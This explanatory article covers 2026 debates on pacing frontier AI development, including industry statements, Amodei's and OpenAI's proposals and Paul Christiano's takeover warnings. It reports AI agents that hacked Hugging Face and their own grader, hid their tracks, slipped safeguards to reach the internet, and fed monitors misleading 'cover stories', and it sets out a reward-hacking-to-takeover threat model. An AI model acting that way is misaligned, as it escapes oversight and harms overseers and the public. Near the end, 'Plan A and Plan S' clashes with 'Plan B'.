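# Autonomous AI agents, self-improving AI and the calls to pace AI development

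## What agents, self-improvement and pacing mean

In the debate about artificial intelligence, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without halting their development. Until 2026, calls to slow AI down came mostly from people outside the companies that build those systems. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop the means for a coordinated slowdown. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan for such a slowdown.

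The change came about because AI systems had broken into real computer networks that nobody had asked them to attack, and AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. People who accept both facts still disagree about what to do. Some think pacing is far too mild, while others expect a slowdown to do more harm than good, or to let rivals, especially China, take the lead. The proposals also apply to different parts of AI development, so understanding them requires knowing how companies build these systems.

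### How a company builds a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with a user's text to calculate a reply. Training produces the weights, so engineers don't write them by hand. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model.

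Training begins with pretraining. Engineers gather and filter a vast amount of text, computer code and other data, and the model learns to predict it piece by piece. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the errors. This stage uses the most computing power, or compute, and UA.News (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming one. The resulting model has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it is not yet good at following instructions.

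Much of the training after pretraining uses reinforcement learning. Developers set the model tasks, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A typical task might be to repair faulty software so that it passes a set of checks. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model scores well in a way the designers did not intend, such as by altering the checks. The German technology site heise reported in *AI Safety Report 2026* that developers increasingly look for gains in ability in this later phase, called post-training. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore not restrict a growing source of progress.

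Testing begins during training and continues after it. The company, sometimes with outside evaluators, measures how the model behaves and what it can do, such as whether it can find and exploit security holes. These tests usually run in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside world. The model then goes into internal use by the company's staff. Its release to customers may follow weeks or months later.

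An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. The term refers to a way of using a model, not a separate kind of model. The model produces a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Developers have made agents that complete longer tasks more reliably and with less human oversight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey of the field.

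AI models act as agents well before release, during much of their reinforcement learning, in testing, and when company staff delegate work to them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, came from agents that OpenAI was testing, with no customer involved. Safeguards that apply only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

When nobody is watching each step, such an agent's actions depend on its alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend. A very capable model can be poorly aligned. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person directs a model towards harm and the model may do exactly what that person wants. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI considers its models harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which makes their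 alignment harder to check.

### When AI helps to build AI

AI now contributes to almost every stage just described. Developers routinely use it to write training code, design hardware and generate artificial training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By the middle of 2026, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Internal use is the stage that matters most here, because that is when a company's newest model reaches the researchers working on the next one.

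Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then helps build the next. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei treats it as a spectrum. The spectrum ranges from work Anthropic has done for years, such as having a model write code that filters data or make the arithmetic on its chips more efficient, to a model building its successor, and that successor building the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this last case "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks AI is not yet capable of it but may be soon.

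Assisted self-improvement falls between these extremes, with people still choosing the questions and judging the results. OpenAI expected AI systems to be doing "a significant fraction" of its research alongside its own staff by March 2028, according to a company post quoted by The Decoder, an AI news site. People who say that self-improvement "has begun" nearly always mean the assisted kind.

AI research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help. Suppose each new generation of models would take twelve months of unaided work. If AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast, each generation takes eight months instead, and the pace stays steady as long as the factor remains 1.5.

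An intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI's own research, requires the factor by which AI speeds up research to keep rising. If it is 1.5 for one generation, 2 for the next and 3 for the one after, the gaps between generations shrink from eight months to six and then to four. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared the point at which this takes hold to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". A chain reaction dies away below its critical point. Similarly, AI can help with AI research for years without causing an explosion if other limits, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take, hold the factor down.

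### Four demands that sound alike

People who want AI development to slow down may be asking for any of four things, and newspapers often use one word for all of them.

| Demand | What it holds back | What carries on | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Customers' access to a finished model | Training, internal use, research | Satisfactory tests, or a set period |
| Pacing | The rate at which frontier capabilities advance | Training and research, at a lower speed | No fixed end; limits can loosen as safeguards improve |
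| Temporary pause | Some kind of training, testing or release | Everything outside the pause | A date, or specific repairs |
| Indefinite stop | All development beyond some level | Work below that level | A stated condition, which may never hold |

A delayed release is the easiest of these to mistake for something stronger. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that holding models back for safety tests isn't pacing, since it "doesn't slow how fast capabilities grow". The company can already be using the model to develop its successor before releasing it to the public. Delay may still prevent harm to customers or by them, and it gives outsiders time to fix the security holes that a new model can find.

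Pacing has to limit the inputs or methods of research. One way is to cap the compute that companies may use, and another is to restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. A more modest measure is a waiting period between the end of a model's training and its use in developing its successors. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would try a 14-day period, Lotz (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI prefers capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which agreed safeguards must be in place before work continues.

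Pacing does not mean quite the same thing in all these schemes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), it means that companies take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and that outside evaluators confirm it. A company that did its safety work quickly could meet that description without slowing down, but a cap on compute would slow it anyway.

The term "temporary pause" can describe very large or very small measures. In November 2026 Anthropic decided to postpone one pretraining run by at least six weeks, which paused one stage of development at one company. UA.News noted that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days. By the same method, the 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by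 about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. Both figures come from his group's own forecasting model, which he thinks slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. They should not carry much weight as predictions, but they illustrate how a "six-week pause" may delay dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks.

Even the people pausing development use the terms inconsistently. OpenAI described its August 2026 suspension of development work on its most advanced models as "pacing", as the technology columnist Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay that also rejects pausing. The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both infeasible and undesirable. He evidently means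 a general halt, which doesn't contradict Anthropic's own delay.

An indefinite stop lasts until a condition is met, not until a set date. The clearest example is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban would not affect today's products. Some positions fall between a pause and a stop. Lifland wants companies to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an international agreement on a slowdown lasting many years. If China refused, he would have them resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

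### The pause letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter came out about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors"; failing that, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce.

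By the definitions above, this was a proposal for a temporary pause with a narrow scope. The signatories wrote that they did not want a halt to AI development in general, and they encouraged work to make existing systems safer and more accurate. They did not explain how anyone would verify compliance, as Fortune (2023) pointed out within days, or how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for how powerful a system is.

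More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked technical detail about where to pause. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru thought it promoted science-fiction scenarios at the expense of harms already occurring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about AI risk, wanted an indefinite halt instead.

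No company paused because of the letter. Six months later, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", but credited the letter with making public fear of AI respectable and helping to push governments towards action. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that companies acknowledged they might need to pause but would not say when or how.

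Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for six months. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, remarked in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that, on a strict reading, the main thing it would have stopped was not happening anyway. Altman gave the senators no reason for the decision, and Marcus guessed that it was based on early test results.

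Amodei has since written that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. This argument is about timing and does not address the letter's other difficulty, verification.

### Dates, 2023 to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a six-month pause.
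- 30 May 2023: Hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority.
- 22 September 2023: The six months ran out without a pause.
- 1–2 November 2023: The British government held an international summit on the safety of frontier AI at Bletchley Park.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI announced GPT-5.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence.
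- July 2026: OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- July 2026: Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry.
- July 2026: More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*.
- August 2026: OpenAI announced a pause in developing its most advanced models.
- 26 August 2026: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.
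- September 2026: Amodei proposed three steps towards pacing: evaluators inside companies, coordination among democracies, and global coordination.
- September 2026: OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.
- September 2026: The White House took steps with China towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
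- September 2026: The White House announced a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence with leading technology companies.
- November 2026: METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, raising $81.3 billion according to UA.News.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run and set out principles for legislation.
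- 30 November 2026: Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.
- 1 December 2026: Lifland welcomed Amodei's proposals as a step in the right direction and called for a pause in AI research and development.

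## The case for pacing made inside the AI companies

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for the tools of a joint slowdown, not yet for the slowdown itself. Their statement consists of two short paragraphs and one request, that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. Written out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI systems may soon be able to do most of the work of AI research themselves.
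2. If they do, AI capabilities may improve faster than people can learn to understand or control the resulting systems.
3. People would then need extra time to deal with the risks, but competition prevents any single company or country from slowing down enough to provide it.
4. A joint slowdown requires technical and political tools that do not exist yet and will take time to develop.
5. Governments and companies should therefore start developing those tools now, before they need them.

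The signatories hedged nearly every step. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities getting out of hand. This hedging makes the argument harder to refute, because someone who thinks a runaway acceleration is unlikely can still accept the conclusion. The effort of developing the tools would be small compared with the harm of needing them and not having them.

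An early list of signatories had 1,171 names, and it later grew to 1,386. The names near the top include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, along with Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The statement doesn't specify when to slow down, by how much or on whose orders, so people who would probably disagree on those questions could all sign it. Their signatures don't commit their employers to anything.

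### How well the steps hold up

AI companies themselves claim that AI may soon automate AI research, and they also supply much of the evidence. In September, OpenAI said its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Because agents can spend days on experiments that lead nowhere, that ratio doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Outsiders cannot easily check such judgements, but the people making them see the newest models first. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, wrote beside his signature that the recent pace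 had been "a shock".

Pachocki's essay of 6 September, *An Alien Mind*, offered a reason why understanding would fall behind. According to The Tribune's *No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise*, he argued that developers grow an AI model through training more than they design it, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would. Researchers have to study a model afterwards to find out what they have made. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects significantly more dangerous models to appear every couple of weeks at the current pace, which would leave very little time to study each one.

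One objection is that AI could speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. Capabilities would then not outrun control, and the case for pacing would be much weaker. The July statement does not answer this objection. Pachocki thinks AI could advance capabilities faster than monitoring and safety, but this is a judgement, and an expert could reasonably make the opposite one.

AI companies can evidently slow down alone for a while, although Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November. Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.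 A company with a three-month lead can spend three months on caution before a rival catches up. But in September Amodei wrote that he would like the field to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research, and no company has a lead that long. This gap is a better argument for joint action than the claim that no company will slow down alone.

Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, thinks people can manage the risks of an intelligence explosion only if they build the tools for pacing "before we need them". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thinks the statement is useful even before any tools exist because it creates common knowledge. Each signatory now knows that the others see a possible need to coordinate, and that the others know this too. This matters to a company that would slow down if its rivals did but has never been sure that they would.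 Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed with more reservations. He wrote that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

As late as June 2026, Amodei was not calling for a slower pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted outside experts to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. He also wanted the government to have the power to block the release of any model that failed. He accepted that AI might one day look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and require stricter rules, but he advised against adopting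 such rules too early.

By 12 September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster "since roughly this summer", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". As evidence, he cites what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own work.

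His other reason is the Hugging Face incident. By his account, OpenAI's agents acted as a swarm against targets that had nothing to do with their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same level of misalignment could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wants every frontier company to act as if it had been responsible for this one.

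Amodei's case for slowing down now depends on both claims being roughly right. The Hugging Face incident suggests that alignment is not keeping up with progress, and agents with the same faults may soon be far more capable. If progress were slow, companies could study what went wrong and correct it before the next generation arrived. Faster progress would also be less worrying if the agents' behaviour came from an unusual test that no company would repeat.

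He proposes to do it in three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outside experts continuous, employee-like access. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of finished models and also of the training process that produces them.
2. Coordination among democracies: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
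3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Bringing in the evaluators is the only step a company can take alone, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators also make the other steps more practical, because competitors have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they can't check whether it is being kept. Coordination among companies needs government support, because some of its most useful forms face legal obstacles. The global step is the vaguest. By November, Amodei was describing it as cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line" on export controls, the American restrictions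 on selling advanced technology abroad. That would mean asking China to slow down while still denying it technology it could use to advance faster.

Training continues under this kind of pacing, and Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast". He rejects a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. He doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, so it is hard to know how far to rely on this promise.

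Some of his reasons for carrying on date from Anthropic's founding. He believes that a company at the front of the field can make its competitors safer, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he claims that after a few such refusals those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which he now wants to slow down. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on balance, but nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the company.

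In November he turned from voluntary steps to law, setting out five principles for federal legislation.

### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people

Pachocki had gone public six days before Amodei, writing in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when it had to, but he did not think that would be enough, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He also warned that power might become extremely concentrated if a few people with powerful computers could command work that once took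 thousands of experts, a danger that is not among Amodei's September reasons.

Altman endorsed Amodei's essay almost at once. He wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and backed giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Pachocki went further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposing common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He also published internal measurements that competitors could use, because he considered shared safety measures more urgent than secrecy.

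On 30 November, Altman and Brockman broadened these ideas, saying that OpenAI wants limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The company would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", but said he was excited anyway.

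OpenAI's position resembles Amodei's, but the reasoning differs. Amodei wants to slow progress so that safety work can catch up, and his September argument sets no limit on capability once it has. OpenAI proposes a limit on capability itself. According to NDTV Profit, the company argues that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. On that view, a company could pass every safety test and still reach the limit, because society has to decide how much smarter than people it wants machines to be. Altman calls this "a very deep question". The difference has little practical effect for now, because Altman, like Amodei, expects alignment and the ability to monitor models to hold progress back first.

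The larger practical difference is in enforcement. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) says OpenAI left out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to one that didn't. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei asks Congress for a regulator that could ban the release of dangerous models, and considers law the only way to ensure widespread compliance. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Its goal is in one respect more ambitious than Anthropic's, but it asks developers to agree on common standards without proposing anyone who could hold them to the agreement.

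OpenAI and Anthropic have also quarrelled about who should be in charge once AI surpasses people. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an Axios report that industry executives are criticising a view they describe as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions over to superintelligent systems. Mowshowitz suspects that the criticism comes mostly from OpenAI. Amodei has called such claims "absurd", NDTV Profit reported, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also disowns the idea. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to keep control by using aligned AI systems to monitor and restrain the others. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set. Nobody senior at either company publicly defends handing over control, and the companies differ more in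 how far they trust each other to prevent it.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry, so that companies would no longer judge their own. This would amount to pacing only if a failed test could hold up training and internal use as well as release. In that case, the body would supply much of what Amodei and OpenAI need, since neither can run a system of thresholds without trusted tests. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist who signed the July statement, counts Hassabis among the AI leaders who have publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

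Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, responded to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", the Indian news agency ANI reported. It is hard to infer much from that, since Musk founded xAI in the same year that he signed the pause letter. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) compared the proposals that the large companies had made by the end of November and found Amodei's more detailed, and more explicit about limits, than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. So far, the companies agree far more on the need for pacing than on any measure that would require it.

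### What employees told Axios in November

A week before the November statements from Anthropic and OpenAI, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. According to them, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. The sources are anonymous, and we can't tell from their number how widely the companies' thousands of staff share their fears. But some of their account matches what staff have said publicly, such as the Anthropic alignment lead's comment in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

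The sources described two technical problems. The first is that reinforcement learning makes models more capable, but more capable models are also better at reward hacking, and some will bypass safety restrictions if that raises their score. The second is oversight. Researchers have long had models write out their reasoning step by step before they act, so that a monitor can catch a dangerous plan. The sources said the most advanced internal models now show less of this reasoning, and some produce a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to trick them, after which many present methods would "go out the window".

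OpenAI's proposal would make the ability to monitor models the test for passing the first threshold. If this account is accurate, the newest models might already fail that test. The proposal, though meant for managing superintelligence at some later date, would then be a reason to hold back now.

Employees at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would not slow the automation of AI research, and it would bring the concentration of power that Pachocki fears closer. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, though these address only the release stage.

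Several of the people who spoke to Axios feared that their companies' executives would choose profits over safety, and some felt that those executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This matters for the case for pacing because Amodei and Altman both explain the speed of development mainly by competition, which a joint agreement would relieve. If the employees are right, a company might keep racing even with such an agreement in place, and outside evaluators would matter at least as much as the agreement itself. Some of Mills's sources thought that researchers could still solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

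## The case for stopping, or slowing far more

People who find the companies' proposals too weak mostly accept the companies' account of the danger, but disagree with them about how much time safety needs and how soon the slowing has to begin. One of these critics, Paul Christiano, helps to oversee OpenAI. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which made ChatGPT possible. He later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series in Toronto named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, speaking for himself, not the board.

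Christiano began with the sentence he considered most important: "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. A president who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people could well die, and that even if nobody did, humanity would lose the power to govern itself. For a takeover to happen, AI must soon become capable enough to win a conflict with people and have a motive to start one.

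### Why he expects much faster progress

Christiano's case that AI will soon be capable enough rests on the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks it suggests that this loop might be strong enough to overcome both a shortage of compute and diminishing returns, as each further improvement becomes harder to find. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He is much less sure when full automation will arrive, and gives a range of several months to several years.

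According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), by November he put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about two thirds, up from one half two months earlier, though he said the data behind the figure deserved little confidence. One of his examples was a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year before. He also cited evidence from METR and Anthropic that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled in six to twelve months.

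The example that alarmed him most was mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more progress in October than the previous decade had. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asks what would happen if machine learning had a month like that. He admits that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on compute, but it also attracts far more money and attention. The comparison is still a weak point in the argument, because a mathematician can check a proof without training anything, while a new training method has to be tested in experiments that use scarce chips.

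### Why a model might turn on its makers

Christiano traces the motive for taking control to reinforcement learning. Developers train agents to earn as much reward as they can, and he expects the agents to still want high scores when they do real work. Cheating, known as reward hacking, also earns high scores if nobody notices it. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Such a model gains from hiding what it does, and gains even more from controlling the system that calculates its score. It then has a reason to act against the people who could take that control back.

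Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident followed this path almost to the end. According to *Експерт от OpenAI*, an account of the lecture in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the agents found they could score better by breaking the rules, then started covering their tracks when they realised that getting caught would count against them. Less than a week later they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal system and could give themselves high marks. They did not yet see people as obstacles or want to take over everything, but Christiano fears that the more capable systems of 2028 might do both. He describes how control of one company could then grow into control of much else.

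Mowshowitz agrees with most of this, but in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he lists ways the chain could break. An AI might collect its reward and stop seeking further control, or it might decide that a larger attempt was too risky. People might also notice in time to repair the damage. He suspects that many readers do not believe such an incident could snowball, and that this is the main source of disagreement. The incident is good evidence that agents will seize control of their own grading, but Christiano has to infer what more capable agents would do next.

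In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano predicts that the training method he helped to invent "will probably break down at some point" as models grow more capable. His non-profit is working on a theoretical alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

### What his estimates assume

Christiano has given several figures for the risk, and news reports often quote them without their conditions.

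| Date (2026) | Period | His estimate of the risk of takeover or loss of control | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | One year | 4% | None; his overall guess |
| 9 September | Three years | 15% | None; his overall guess |
| 9 November | Three years | "High", with no figure | None; his overall view |
| 9 November | Not stated | About 50% | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can |
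| 16 November | One year | Closer to 10% than to 1% | None stated |
| 16 November | One year | Well above 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |

The 50% figure assumes that developers take the very fastest route, but it has been repeated without that condition. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who introduced the published lectures, spoke of driving the risk "down from 50%", as if that were the present level. Christiano had said that he hoped the probability was much lower, because he did not expect developers to take that route, though he thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. On the podcast he also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down, which is a forecast of capability, not takeover.

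Christiano's estimate of the risk of AI takeover in the coming year rose from 4% in September to roughly 10% by mid-November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, traces the change to the mathematical results and to METR's findings at Anthropic. Christiano calls all these figures subjective opinions and has no model that produces them. They are useful mainly as a record of how worried he is and how fast his worry grew.

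### Slowing down while it is still possible

A company that builds a dangerously capable model can try to hold it back until it is safe. Christiano doubts that this would work with present security, because a hostile government could steal the model, or the methods for making it, and race ahead. The company would then have a rival just as advanced and perhaps less careful, and could no longer wait safely. Amodei treats a lead over competitors as time that a company can use to be careful. If Christiano is right, the company may lose that time when it needs it.

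He therefore wants developers to stop improving their algorithms for pretraining and reinforcement learning until they can protect them, a more specific demand than any in the companies' proposals. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the companies "should stop that right now". Such methods spread easily even without theft. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI and Anthropic, reaching staff messages or shared code, and could have copied most of the work on algorithms. He thinks fixing their security would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. He also forecasts that superintelligence could arrive within that time if nobody slowed down.

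The pause is meant to make a later and more important slowdown possible, so he also wants better governance and ways of noticing when development goes wrong. His third lecture covered transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. In his September statement he argued that companies could begin on their own by publishing evidence about risks and how well their safeguards work. He admits few people share his view that work on algorithms should stop, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

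Mowshowitz thinks nobody can protect the weights of a model already on sale from a determined state when copies of it run in the data centres of several cloud companies. A model that stays inside its company has at least some chance of being protected. If he is right, six to twelve months of security work would protect a company's methods and unreleased models much better than the models it sells.

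### Many years and an international agreement

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, thinks the world needs far more time than that. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "with the right choices" people can make the risks of AI very small, and he said little about other countries. Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, though he notes that Amodei doesn't say so outright. The group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement.

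This argument depends on the estimate of "many years". The group does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. A year or two is about as much extra time as Amodei asked for in September. Neither side can prove its estimate, since nobody has solved the problem yet. But a plan that relies on the shorter estimate has little to fall back on if the work takes longer.

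The group wants AI research to pause while negotiators work on an agreement. The pause would also show China that the United States was serious. Lifland offers two models for the agreement, which he calls Plan A and Plan S.

Under Plan B, if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence whatever the consequences, American companies would resume development slowly and the United States would try to slow China down. This looks much like Amodei's current proposal to slow down at home while using export controls to hold China back. The group mainly objects that he would settle for this before trying for something better.

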